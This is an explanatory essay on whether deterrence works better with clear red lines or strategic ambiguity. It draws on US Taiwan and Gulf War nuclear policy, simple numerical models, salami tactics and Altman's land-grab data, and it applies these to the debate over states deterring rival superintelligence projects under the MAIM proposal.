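# Strategic ambiguity or explicit red lines: how AI deterrence compares with nuclear, cyber and criminal deterrence

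## Deterrence, red lines and the kinds of ambiguity

Deterrence means discouraging an action by convincing whoever might take it that they should expect to lose more than they would gain. States deter invasions with armies and nuclear weapons, and courts deter crime with fines and prison. Since early 2025, writers on security have argued over whether states could deter one another from building dangerous artificial intelligence (AI). Much of that argument concerns how precisely a government should state what would provoke it and how it would respond, whether it wants to stop a rival's AI project or protect its own from thieves and saboteurs. Officials have faced the same choice over nuclear weapons, Taiwan and attacks on computer networks, and they have not always made the same decision.

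### The basic vocabulary

Suppose a shop owner wants to keep commuters from leaving their cars in the shop's car park all day. The owner could install a barrier that lifts only for customers, so that a commuter's attempt to park would fail. Strategists call this denial. Or the owner could hire a tow truck, so that commuters could park but would regret it, which is punishment. *Grand Strategy* (2025), from the think tank Defense Priorities, treats these as the two main types of deterrence, and military planners match forces to them. *Deterring Russia and Iran*, from the US research organisation RAND, associates the ability to reinforce a region quickly with denial, and extra strike forces with punishment.

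Schaub (2009) describes the target of a threat as comparing the expected value of complying with that of defying. Denial reduces what the target expects to gain by defying, and punishment increases what the target expects to lose. Suppose a commuter can park without permission in a private lot, where a towed car costs $200 to recover, or pay $20 a day to park elsewhere. If the commuter thinks the chance of a tow is one in twenty, the expected loss is $10, so they park in the lot. If they think it is one in five, the expected loss is $40, so they park elsewhere. The commuter acts on their own estimate, whatever the lot's owner privately intends.

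Now the owner puts up a sign reading "We tow cars after two hours." The two-hour limit is a red line, a threshold that one party tells another not to cross, under threat of a response. The sign is the owner's declaratory policy. A government's declaratory policy is what it says publicly about when and how it would respond, as distinct from its internal plans. The owner, for example, may have privately told the towing firm not to tow anyone before noon. Credibility is the other side's belief that the threatener is able and willing to carry out the threat. The owner's threat has very little credibility if the sign is rusty and nobody has ever seen a tow truck in the car park.

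Thomas Schelling, an economist whose work shaped much of modern deterrence theory, set out what a threat needs in order to work. Lonergan (2025) summarises his requirements in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. The threatener must communicate the threat clearly, and must know what the adversary values so that the threat bears on it. The threat must also be credible, and a state can add to its credibility with costly signals of its ability and resolve. Finally, the threat must include some reassurance, so that the adversary believes compliance will spare it the punishment. If a car park's owner tows cars at random, for example, a commuter gains nothing by leaving on time.

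Lonergan also distinguishes deterrence, which upholds the status quo by preventing an action, from compellence, which tries to change behaviour that has already begun. On this view, deterrence has failed if the threatener has had to use force. Lonergan notes, however, that Russian strategists treat deterrence as more of a continuum that spans peace and war.

### What a threat can leave unclear

The two-hour sign is precise about three things, and the owner could make any one of them vague without changing the others. "We tow cars that stay too long" leaves the threshold unclear. "We take action against cars after two hours" leaves the response unclear, since it could be a note on the windscreen or a tow. "We may tow cars after two hours" leaves it unclear whether the owner will respond at all.

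Strategic ambiguity is the deliberate use of any of these. Because one phrase covers all three, people who argue about whether a state "has red lines" often mean different things. Under calculated ambiguity, for example, the United States neither promises nor rules out nuclear retaliation for a chemical or biological attack. An adversary can tell fairly well which attacks the policy covers but has to guess how the United States would respond.

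US policy on defending Taiwan mixes precision and vagueness more thoroughly. Taiwan is a self-governing democracy that China regards as its territory. When Washington switched diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, now in the U.S. Code as *Taiwan Relations* (2024). Congress declared that the United States would regard any effort to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means, "including by boycotts or embargoes", as a threat to the peace of the region and "of grave concern". The Act also made it US policy to supply defensive arms and to maintain the capacity to resist force or coercion against the island, but its declaration of policy includes no promise to use that capacity.

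Later Congresses made parts of this more specific. In 2021 Congress made it policy to keep the capacity to resist a "fait accompli", which it defined as China using force to invade and seize control of Taiwan before the United States can respond effectively. In 2024 it directed sanctions officials to prepare joint plans with European governments for a list of cases that includes the overthrow of Taiwan's governing institutions, a naval blockade, the seizure of its outlying islands, and a cyberattack that threatens its civilian or military infrastructure. The law comes close to a checklist of triggers for economic sanctions, but it leaves officials to decide which measures are appropriate.

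The current official wording dates from December 2025, when the White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* (2025) said the administration would maintain its "longstanding declaratory policy", under which Washington "does not support any unilateral change to the status quo" between Taiwan and the mainland. Analysts read small changes in such sentences closely. In February 2025 the State Department had still written that it would "oppose" unilateral changes "from either side", while deleting a line that said it did not support Taiwanese independence (Taipei Times, 2025). The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Weekly Update* (2025) judged the move from "oppose" to "does not support" a softening, though within a broadly continuous policy.

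The White House was much more definite about forces. It promised a military able to deny aggression anywhere in the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines, and spoke of strengthening US and allied capacity to "deny any attempt to seize Taiwan". Washington does not say whether a president would order those forces to fight. On the flight home from Beijing in May 2026, a reporter asked President Trump whether the United States would defend the island. "I'm not going to say that," Trump replied, according to Senate Democrats' transcript, *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026). He added that China's president, Xi Jinping, had asked him the same question that day and got the same answer: "I don't talk about that."

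Two further meetings have not changed the formula. After the September talks at the White House, the US ambassador in Beijing said that Taiwan policy was unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks* (2026). After the November talks in Shenzhen, AsiaOne's *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026), a Reuters report, included Xi's warning but no new American wording.

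An invasion would therefore cross a threshold that everyone can see, but the threshold for lesser actions is less clear. Congress named boycotts and embargoes but left "other forms of coercion" open, and the White House did not define the "status quo". Washington has made part of its response public (arms sales, planning for sanctions) but does not say whether it would fight. Unlike in the car park example, this silence is meant to influence two audiences. According to the South China Morning Post's *Washington says it is still against Taiwan independence despite ‘fact sheet’ change*, the policy aims both to deter Beijing from invading and to dissuade Taipei from seeking independence. An unconditional promise to fight might embolden Taipei, and a flat refusal might encourage Beijing to invade.

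Vagueness can also be unintentional. In *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026), Jacques deLisle argued that the year's summits and visits were producing an "unstrategic ambiguity" in US commitments. The May transcript gives his argument some support. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed arms sales to Taiwan in detail. When a reporter objected that President Reagan had assured Taiwan in 1982 that Washington would not consult Beijing on such sales, Trump answered that the 1980s were a long time ago. Listeners in Beijing or Taipei may be unable to tell whether Washington is staying silent on purpose or has not settled its policy, and the two call for different responses.

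### The dispute over AI

Lawyers call a precise threshold a rule and an imprecise one a standard. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes in advance what the law forbids. A standard, such as the duty to take "reasonable care", leaves a judge or official to decide later whether someone's conduct fell short.

The question entered discussions of AI through *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, a technology executive. The paper concerns superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects. Several critics replied that MAIM could not work because it had no red lines, meaning clear thresholds of AI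 development that would provoke sabotage.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) rejected the objection on two grounds. They said the original paper did name a red line, an "intelligence recursion", which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems develop their successors. They also denied that deterrence requires precise red lines specified in advance, arguing that it works by shaping how others perceive risk. They recommended using precise thresholds, strategic ambiguity and ongoing communication to do this.

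They draw comparisons with cyber deterrence and with law. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has specified exactly where that threshold lies, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. Laws also constrain behaviour every day with vague words like "reasonable". The grid example is weak evidence on its own, since rivals may have held back for reasons unrelated to the threat. The legal comparison is more relevant, but it depends on institutions that states in conflict do not share.

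The critics can draw on Schelling's list. A rival that does not know which step will bring sabotage cannot reliably avoid that step or count on being left alone if it holds back. Governments also often receive practical advice to be specific. The RAND analysts urged Washington to define more precisely the actions it wants to deter, instead of describing them as "malign influence".

The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that red lines cannot be arbitrarily vague, and they dismiss "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a term with no agreed definition) as an empty threshold that would not shape a rival's expectations. They differ from their critics on how much the parties must settle before the threat can deter. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with an ambiguous threshold and let detailed talks between states sharpen it over time. They want more clarity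 about the response from the outset, in the form of an escalation ladder, an ordered set of responses from mild to severe that lets each side see what comes next. MAIM as they describe it resembles US policy on Taiwan in being definite on some points and open on others, though not on the same points.

Their fallback is harder to reconcile with the definitions above. If talks fail to produce a shared understanding, they write, the rival will learn from early acts of sabotage that it has crossed a line. By Lonergan's definition, deterrence has already failed at that point and compellence has begun. The rival might read a damaged data centre as a message or as the start of a war, and a precise warning would at least have raised that question beforehand.

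### Who deters whom, and from what

Lonergan doubts that one state can work well to deter another from building superintelligence by threatening it. The threatening state may not be able to picture the future system clearly enough to describe it, and may have no reliable indicators that a rival is close to a tipping point. If everyone expects the system to bring an enormous strategic advantage, no threat may be large enough to outweigh it. A threat against "development" also depends on a clear line between having the capability and not having it. Lonergan thinks it is more feasible to deter particular uses of military AI in particular situations, and points to cyber conflict, where great powers have struggled to deter malicious activity in general but have done better against specific attacks.

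Finding something to threaten is much easier. Advanced AI depends on power supplies, chips and data centres, and Lonergan accepts that threatening these could influence a rival's calculations. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the data centres are too large and give off too much heat for a state to hide them easily underground.

A state may also want to deter the theft or sabotage of its own AI. Here the threshold seems easier to draw, because a break-in is a distinct event, while research progresses gradually. But states spy on each other constantly. On the same flight in May 2026, Trump responded to a question about Chinese espionage by saying that "we spy like hell on them, too". A threat against all spying would therefore not be credible, so a government has to limit its threat to some more serious category. The White House attempted this in its 2025 strategy, which promised to end "grand-scale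 intellectual property theft and industrial espionage" without saying how much theft counts as grand-scale or how it would respond. A state that adopts MAIM would also be threatening to sabotage its rival's data centres while forbidding the rival to sabotage its own, so it would need to explain which projects are fair targets and why.

Governments deter companies as well. Private firms build most advanced AI, and Lonergan points out that a government may seek to deter these firms instead of a rival state, or to deter a rival state through them, and that their interests differ from those of either state. A government has tools against a company on its own territory that it lacks abroad. It can demand documents, send inspectors and impose fines, and if it writes a vague standard into law, a court can eventually decide what the standard meant. Two rival states seldom have a court that both would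 obey, so each judges for itself whether the other has crossed the line.

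## How a clear or an unclear threshold changes a rival's choice

When no court can rule on whether a rival has crossed a line, the rival's behaviour depends on what it expects the threatener to do. A small model shows how a clear or a vague threshold changes that expectation.

Suppose the rival chooses how far to push a project, on a scale from 0 to 10, and values each unit of advance at 1. The threatener promises to punish any advance past its line. The expected penalty, L, is the chance the threatener carries out the punishment times the damage the punishment would do. For example, a 40 per cent chance of damage worth 20 gives L = 8. The rival is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average outcomes, and the penalty is the same however far past the line it goes.

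### One rival and one line

If the line is at 6 and everyone knows it, stopping there is worth 6 to the rival. A rival that crosses the line does best by going all the way to 10, which is worth 10 − L. So the rival stops at 6 whenever L is more than 4.

Now suppose the threatener doesn't reveal where the line is, and the rival thinks it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 4 to 8. Stopping at 4 is safe and worth 4. Each further unit up to 8 gains the rival 1 but adds a quarter to the chance that it has crossed the line, an expected loss of L/4. If L is more than 4, going a little past 4 loses more than it gains, so the rival either stops at 4 or goes all the way to 10. It stops at 4 only if L is more than 6.

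| Expected penalty (L) | Value of going to 10 | Clear line at 6 | Unclear line from 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | Rival goes to 10 | Rival goes to 10 |
| 5 | 5 | Rival stops at 6 | Rival goes to 10 |
| 8 | 2 | Rival stops at 6 | Rival stops at 4 |

At L = 8, a rival holds back two units more when the threshold is unclear than when it is clear. At L = 5, only the clear threshold restrains the rival at all. Under the unclear one, the rival would have to stay back at 4 to be safe, so it has more to gain by ignoring the threat.

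An openly announced line at 4 would have the same effect as the unclear one at every value of L. In this simple setting, vagueness works only by making the rival act as if the line were at its strictest possible point. A threatener could still prefer to be vague, since few would believe a promise to fight over an advance from 4 to 5, and the promise would put the threatener under pressure to keep it. But if the rival decides that nobody would fight over so little, it will stop treating 4 as a possible line, and the extra restraint will disappear.

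Much of the harm at L = 5 comes from the flat penalty, which gives a rival no reason to stop once it has crossed the line. Suppose instead that the penalty grows by 1.25 for each unit past the line. The average penalty for going to 10 is still 5, but the rival now stops at 7.2 when the line is unclear and at 6 when it is clear. This gives some support to the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend, because making the response clear can offset part of the harm from an unclear threshold.

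### Errors, accidents and unknown odds

A threatener may announce a line at 6 but be unable to tell exactly where the rival is. Suppose its estimate of the rival's position can be wrong by up to 2 in either direction, with every error equally likely. A rival at 5 then has a one-in-four chance of appearing to be past 6, and a rival at 7 has a three-in-four chance. The rival would face the same odds from an unclear line between 4 and 8, so it makes the same choices. Stating the line precisely achieves little unless the threatener can measure the rival's position just as precisely, which is particularly hard with progress in AI.

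The rival can also cross by accident. Suppose it may end up as much as 1 above or below the point it aims for. At L = 8, if it knows that the line is at 6, it aims for 5 and never crosses. With the unclear line, it would have to aim for 3 to be completely safe, but it aims for 4 because the extra advance is worth a one-in-sixteen chance of crossing by mistake. If it does cross, the threatener must either punish a rival that was trying to be careful or let the crossing pass and look weak. And a rival that has already incurred a flat penalty has no further reason to stop short of 10.

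So far the rival has known the odds of enforcement, even when it did not know where the line was. Governments seldom know those odds. Many people avoid bets whose odds they cannot work out, a tendency that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Suppose the threatened damage is 20 and the rival knows only that the chance of enforcement is between 10 and 40 per cent. A rival that uses the midpoint, 25 per cent, takes L to be 5 and, facing the unclear line, goes to 10. A rival that plans for the worst uses 40 per cent, takes L to be 8 and stops at 4. Doubt about the response therefore helps the threatener. Extra pessimism about the line's position changes nothing, since a rival that goes to 10 crosses the line wherever it is.

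*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* applies this aversion to US policy on Taiwan. In its model, ambiguity deters best because China holds back as if the United States would fight, while Taiwan prepares as if the United States would not. Only a power sufficiently stronger than its competitor can sustain this strategy. Once China is about as strong as the United States and can offer Taiwan guarantees of its own, the United States does better to make a firm commitment to keep Taiwan from switching sides, even though this deters China somewhat less.

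The result depends on both audiences fearing the worst, and a more hopeful government may treat the same vagueness as permission. In the numerical example, an optimist takes L to be only 2 and goes to 10 even when the line is clear. Benson's *Constructing International Security* gives Britain's conduct in July 1914 as the most famous case of people blaming a vague commitment for a war. The foreign minister, Edward Grey, would neither promise Germany that Britain would stay neutral nor give France and Russia firm guarantees.

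Schelling gave a different reason why uncertainty could deter. A threat to start a nuclear war on purpose is hard to believe, because carrying it out would also ruin the state that made it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) proposed "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state only has to convince others that a confrontation might get out of hand, not that it would choose catastrophe. In the model, a 1 per cent chance of damage worth 800 gives the same L as a 40 per cent chance of damage worth 20.

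In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States set a clear threshold, but how it would respond if the threshold was crossed remained uncertain. In October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring "a full retaliatory response". In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling pointed out that this threat probably contradicted Kennedy's own policy of keeping responses in proportion. He still found it believable. He argued that even if Kennedy had promised restraint, a single missile could have set off all-out war, because no government can guarantee its own moderation in every circumstance.

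Schelling recommended vagueness only in some cases. He thought that deterrence often required a state to give up its own options visibly, so that the enemy has to take the last step towards a clash. This was the opposite of what the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had proposed in 1954, which was that Washington should not let an enemy know in advance when, where and how it would react to aggression. Schelling wrote that deterrence usually fails because someone thought they saw a loophole that the American government had neglected to close.

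### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

The best-known formal model of strategic ambiguity concerns uncertainty about whether a state has weapons of mass destruction, although people sometimes cite formal work on ambiguity as though it were about red lines. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may have acquired such weapons and a big power that is deciding whether to attack it. The small power, which fears an attack, creates ambiguity about what it has by refusing inspections. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had no such weapons in the late 1990s, but Saddam refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies.

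The big power in the model can be a dove, which never attacks an unarmed or ordinary opponent; a hawk, which attacks even if it thinks the small power is armed; or an opportunist, which attacks only if it thinks the small power is probably unarmed. If inspectors always reveal the truth, an opportunist attacks whenever they find no weapons, so the small power has a strong reason to arm. If the big power can't tell whether the small power is armed, doubt alone deters some opportunists, so the small power gains less by arming.

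Suppose a weapons programme costs the small power 1, works half the time, and would save it 5 if it were attacked. If it intends to keep any weapons secret, the programme is worth starting only when the chance of an attack is above 40 per cent (1 divided by half of 5). The small power has to arm some of the time, because if it never did, nobody would be in doubt and so nobody would be deterred. When it has weapons, it keeps them secret because revealing them might suggest that its leader is one of the rare reckless ones who would share them with terrorists.

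Whether ambiguity helps the big power depends on how much arming costs. If arming is very expensive, the small power will not arm even under full inspection, so ambiguity doesn't help. If it is cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, and an opportunistic big power would prefer to know whether it has. Between these extremes, Baliga and Sjöström found that every type of big power can do better when the small power doesn't reveal whether it is armed, because the small power is then less likely to arm. However, some opportunists attack a country that turns out to be armed, which disclosure would have prevented. In one version of the model, the big power can also send a tough message that amounts to a demand for inspections, and the small power responds by trying to arm.

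None of this shows that a threatener should hide its own red line. Schram (2020) comes closer to that question and models a rising state that does not know how fast it can grow before a rival reacts. The rival can accept the rise, go to war, or slow it with low-level operations ("hassling"), and only the rival knows how good it is at hassling. Schram found that a greater ability to hassle can leave the rival worse off, because the rising state changes its behaviour in response and the rival benefits less from its private knowledge.

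### Advancing in small steps

A rival can reach its final position through a series of smaller moves. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, imagines how the Soviet Union might have taken West Berlin without ever clearly invading it. In this scenario, the Soviets send military advisers to East Germany, then tanks for training. They stage incidents along the edge of the city, bring in a division to keep the peace, and eventually cut the road to the West. At each stage, the Americans have to decide whether this is the invasion they had promised to resist.

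Strategists use the term "salami tactics" for advancing in steps too small for any one of them to justify the threatened response. The phrase goes back at least to the late 1940s, when Mátyás Rákosi, Hungary's Communist leader, described cutting off his domestic rivals like slices of salami. In Schelling's example, a child forbidden to go in the water sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades, and before long its parents are telling it not to swim out of sight.

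*Salami Tactics* (2021), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, models the problem from both sides. The defender accepts a loss when it would lose more by retaliating than the present and future influence it could save. Suppose the defender loses 3 if it retaliates and 1 for each unit the rival advances. It would retaliate against a leap from 6 to 10, which would lose it 4, but not against a single step, which would lose it only 1. The rival can therefore move from 6 to 10 in four steps without retaliation, even though the line is perfectly clear.

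The threatener would retaliate against the first step if it recognised it as the first of four, so the rival has good reason to look as though it is about to stop. *Salami Tactics* lists conditions that favour this approach, including a defender with little fear of further advances and gains that are easy to make and hard to reverse. The rival may also claim that a step was a mistake. Schelling noted that a state can probe a commitment while "pretending the trespass was inadvertent or unauthorized" if it meets resistance. This is a problem for a threatener that wants to forgive real accidents, because a rival can exploit the same leniency by passing off deliberate steps as accidents.

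The rival also learns from each step that brings no response. Suppose it initially thinks the threat is equally likely to be real or a bluff, and believes that a real threatener would respond as soon as its line was crossed. With the unclear line, the rival's estimate of the chance of a bluff rises from 50 per cent at 4 to 57 per cent at 5, 67 per cent at 6, 80 per cent at 7 and 100 per cent at 8. With a clear line at 6, it learns nothing until it passes 6, when it immediately finds out whether the threat is a bluff. An unclear line therefore makes a bluffer lose credibility gradually rather than all at once. Silence also tells the rival where a real line could be. If the threat is real and the rival has reached 7 without a response, the line must be between 7 and 8.

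The result changes again if the threatener always gives a harmless warning at its line before it punishes anyone, because the rival can then advance from 4 in small steps and stop when warned. At L = 8 the rival goes as far as the line, which is at 6 on average, so ambiguity no longer produces extra restraint. At L = 5 the threatener gains, because the rival advances in small steps instead of going straight to 10, and in three cases out of four it stops when warned. This result does not apply to the early acts of sabotage in Hendrycks and Khoja's fallback, which would not be harmless.

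During the Cold War, the United States relied more on troops than on the wording of its threats to counter salami tactics. American forces in Western Europe were too few to win a land war, but Slantchev explains that they acted as a tripwire. The Soviet Union could overcome them only with an attack so large that its purpose would be unmistakable, and after thousands of American deaths the United States would almost certainly have fought. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman argued that a clear declaratory policy is "no panacea" against small seizures and that tripwires are often the better tool, though deploying them can provoke the other side.

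### Lines that both sides can recognise

Unlike the numbers on a scale from 0 to 10, some real thresholds stand out from the alternatives. Nothing distinguishes 6 from 6.1 on such a scale, so a rival at 6.1 can reasonably doubt that anyone would start a fight over the difference. Schelling argued that people who cannot negotiate openly tend to settle on focal points, which are options that stand out to everyone. Two sides in a war can observe a limit of "no poison gas" without ever discussing it, but they would struggle to observe a limit of "a little poison gas" because no particular amount stands out. Focal points, which also include rivers and national borders, can therefore be clear even when nobody has announced them. Announcing an arbitrary number does not make it a focal point.

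Altman identified four weaknesses that a rival can exploit in a red line. The line can be arbitrary. It can be imprecise, so that the parties disagree about where it lies. It can be incomplete, forbidding one route to a gain but not another. It can also be unverifiable, so that the threatener cannot tell whether the rival has crossed it. A two-hour parking limit is imprecise if nobody knows when the clock starts, incomplete if it covers cars but not vans, and unverifiable if nobody records arrivals. Strategic ambiguity deliberately makes a line imprecise, but a threatener that removes the imprecision by choosing an exact number may still have the other three problems. Altman and Miller have asked which of these weaknesses a state could exploit in red lines against nuclear programmes.

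In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), Altman described crises as contests in which each side looks for ways to advance without firing on the other. One of the two main cases was the Berlin Blockade of 1948–1949. The Soviet Union closed the land routes to West Berlin without attacking the Western garrisons. The Western powers replied with an airlift, which Moscow could have stopped only by shooting down aircraft. Each side acted without crossing the other's red line against the use of force. On this account, the side that finds the better way around the other's red lines can gain without testing the other's resolve, so the outcome of a crisis need not depend on which government seems more willing to fight.

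### What the record of land grabs can show

An armed robber who wants a wallet can shoot the owner and take it, demand it at gunpoint, or grab it and bet that the owner won't fight to get it back. Altman calls the last option a fait accompli and found that states use it far more successfully than demands. From 1918 to 2016, states seized territory in 112 such land grabs, while only 13 publicly declared threats persuaded a state to give territory up, according to figures quoted in The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?*.

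Two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 in Altman's thesis data targeted a geographical grey area, meaning either an island awkwardly placed between two countries' core territories or a stretch of unclear border. Altman concluded that grey areas make seizures more likely because they make it easier to seize something without causing a war. The record for islands fits this. Of the 36 island grabs Altman counted since 1918, only the one in the Falklands led to war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any case during the century before 2018.

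These figures are good evidence that states look for gaps and often get away with exploiting them. They are weaker evidence of how much the gaps matter, because the two-thirds figure counts only places that somebody tried to seize. If grey areas made up a tenth of all the places a state could have seized, they attracted land grabs at eighteen times the rate of clearly defined places. If they made up half, the rate was only double.

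Grey areas also tend to differ from other territory in ways unrelated to clarity. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* observes that most of Altman's cases involved small islands, rugged and thinly populated land, or covert infiltration of mountains. A defender might decline to fight over a small island because it is worth little, even if it had drawn a clear line. Altman's 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, and the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) reports that many of the motives involved image, domestic politics or the ambitions of military officers. An attacker who seizes an island to impress voters is not weighing the value of the land against L. *Taking Territory* also traces many wars since 1945 to miscalculated faits accomplis, so the low number of wars over islands does not mean that they are safe elsewhere.

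The data also cannot show whether deliberate ambiguity deters. The grey areas on Altman's maps mostly come from geography and disputed borders, and few defenders chose them as a strategy. If an unclear threat led a government to imagine the worst and stay well back, that case would not appear among the land grabs.

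## US nuclear policy since the Gulf War

Unlike most of the defenders in Altman's records, American officials have deliberately left part of their nuclear policy unclear, and have done so since at least the winter of 1990–1991. The United States was then preparing to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and wanted to keep Saddam Hussein from using chemical or biological weapons. James Baker, then secretary of state, coined the term "calculated ambiguity" for this policy and believed that it had worked. Many later officials agreed, and cited the Gulf War as a reason to keep making ambiguous threats.

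### What Bush threatened and what he had decided

Iraq had often used chemical weapons in its eight-year war with Iran, as Buch and Sagan recalled in *Why Saddam never used chemical arms* (2013). On 9 January 1991, a week before the American-led coalition began bombing, Baker met Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva and handed over a letter from President George H. W. Bush to Saddam. In the letter, published in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1991), Bush warned Saddam not to use chemical or biological weapons or destroy Kuwait's oil fields, and wrote that Saddam would be "directly responsible" for any terrorism against members of the coalition. He added that the American people "would demand the strongest possible response".

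Bush was fairly precise about the acts he was forbidding but vague about the consequences, and he never used the word "nuclear". Baker was more specific about one response when he spoke to Aziz. He said that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the United States would aim to eliminate the Iraqi regime as well as free Kuwait, and he called this a promise rather than a threat. Terrill (2009), in *Escalation and Intrawar Deterrence During Limited Wars in the Middle East*, argues that Baker was staking American credibility so that Washington could not easily back down.

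Other officials gave stronger or weaker hints. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the commander of the American forces, had privately proposed telling Baghdad outright that the United States would answer chemical weapons with nuclear ones. The administration did not do so, and at a press conference on 30 January Schwarzkopf said only that the rules of the campaign would "probably change". A Marine commander promised "something terrible" and later admitted he had made it up. The defence secretary, Richard Cheney, pointed out that Israel might retaliate with unconventional weapons. The vice president, Dan Quayle, said he couldn't imagine Bush choosing to use nuclear weapons, but added that one never rules options out. On 5 February Bush told reporters he would leave the matter to "a very fuzzy interpretation".

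Bush had already decided against nuclear retaliation. *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (Sagan, 2000) collects the evidence from officials' memoirs. At Camp David on 24 December 1990, Bush and his advisers discussed how to respond if Iraq used chemical weapons. According to the memoir Bush wrote with his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, nobody proposed nuclear retaliation, and Bush rejected it even for a chemical or biological attack. They wrote that they avoided nuclear threats, "spoken or unspoken", because it is bad practice to threaten something you don't intend to do, but they saw no point in easing any fear Saddam had.

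Baker confirms the decision in his memoir, but his account is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody made an unspoken threat. He wrote that he "deliberately left the impression" with Aziz that Iraqi use of such weapons could bring tactical nuclear retaliation. Military planners may not have known this was a bluff. Stephen Schwartz, a critic of the policy, wrote in *Miscalculated Ambiguity* (1998) that Bush's decision apparently never reached the Defense Department.

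### Why Iraq held back

Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons against the coalition, but it did commit the other two acts that Bush had forbidden. Saddam ordered terrorist attacks on American targets, and Iraqi special forces set fires throughout Kuwait's oil fields. Sagan treats this as a reason to doubt that the letter deterred anything, since it covered three acts and prevented at most one. His judgment is a little harsh, because in Geneva Baker had tied the threat against the regime to chemical and biological weapons alone. Saddam had some reason to expect a harsher punishment for using those weapons than for burning oil wells.

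Several Iraqis later said the nuclear threat had deterred Iraq. General Wafic al-Samarrai, a former head of military intelligence, said Saddam had heard "very clearly" from his advisers that the Americans would respond with nuclear weapons. In August 1995, after UN inspectors had forced Iraqi officials to admit they had put biological agents into missile warheads, Aziz and others said the American warning had kept Iraq from firing them.

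Rolf Ekeus, who led the inspectors and heard this explanation in person, said six months later that he was "quite sure" the nuclear threat had not been decisive. He thought Iraq was presenting itself as a victim in order to end UN sanctions. Sagan, citing an unnamed Arab diplomat, adds that Saddam also had a motive at home, because telling Iraqi commanders that the regime had spared the people a nuclear holocaust looked better than admitting that its leaders were afraid for themselves.

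That fear is a rival explanation, since removal from power was the punishment Baker had described most plainly. Isegoria's blog post *Saddam Hussein feared a U.S. nuclear strike during the Gulf War* quotes Baker as saying that the captured Saddam recalled the warning in Geneva when interrogators asked why he had not used chemical weapons. Even if Saddam did say this, Baker had threatened the regime and hinted at nuclear weapons in the same meeting, so the recollection doesn't show which threat mattered.

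Saddam may also have thought he could win without chemical weapons. According to Terrill, he had concluded from the Vietnam War that Americans would not tolerate heavy losses, and he told his staff that Iraq would win if it lost four soldiers for every American. A gas attack might have strengthened American support for the war when he was trying to weaken it. Coalition troops also had good protective equipment. Iraqi troops had poor equipment, and Schwartz notes that at the start of the ground war the wind would have blown gas back over them.

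UN inspectors also found the chemical and biological warheads crude, and some thought they might not fly accurately, if at all. Ekeus put more weight on the speed of the coalition's attack. Iraq had moved 157 bombs filled with biological agents to airfields in the west and made 25 missile warheads ready, but in his view the Iraqis "never managed to get their act together". Other evidence counts against a purely technical explanation. The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents*, a summary of talks by scholars who had studied Iraqi records, reports that the head of Iraq's weapons programmes told Saddam in January 1991 that all the chemical and biological weapons were ready for use. If Saddam believed this, defects in the warheads would not have restrained him.

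Israel gave Saddam another reason for caution. In 1988 its defence minister, Yitzhak Rabin, had said that if Iraq attacked, Israel would hit back "100 times harder". Saddam wanted Israel to enter the war, because he expected Arab governments to leave the coalition rather than fight alongside Israel, but he did not want a nuclear strike. Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel, all with conventional warheads. Terrill reports that the missile commanders had standing orders to fire as soon as war broke out, but needed Saddam's explicit permission to use chemical or biological warheads.

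Finally, Iraq may have been keeping its chemical weapons in reserve as a deterrent. Aziz said in August 1990 that Iraq would use them only if the United States used nuclear weapons first. Iraqi officials later told inspectors that a special missile unit had authority to fire the chemical weapons if a nuclear strike destroyed Baghdad. On this account, Saddam did not use them in the war because the nuclear attack they were meant to deter never happened.

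Sagan concluded that "ambiguous threats produced ambiguous results", and researchers who have used the captured records still disagree about how much deterrence mattered. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, concluded that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal role. The Washington Institute's summary credits deterrence, but attributes it to several factors rather than any single policy. *Iraq versus the United States*, a book chapter based on private conversations among Iraqi leaders, describes them preparing for a nuclear strike in case they had misjudged the American threshold. These preparations are good evidence that they took the possibility of a strike seriously, but don't show that they would have used chemical weapons without that threat.

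### The commitment trap

Sagan thinks that nuclear threats can deter chemical and biological attacks. He opposes them because of how they do it. Sagan lists five things that affect an adversary's estimate of the chance that the United States would carry out a threat:

- how much the United States has at stake;
- what it would suffer if the adversary struck back;
- whether its leader has a reputation for toughness;
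- whether other countries would see the response as legitimate;
- what its leader would lose in reputation by making a threat and not acting on it.

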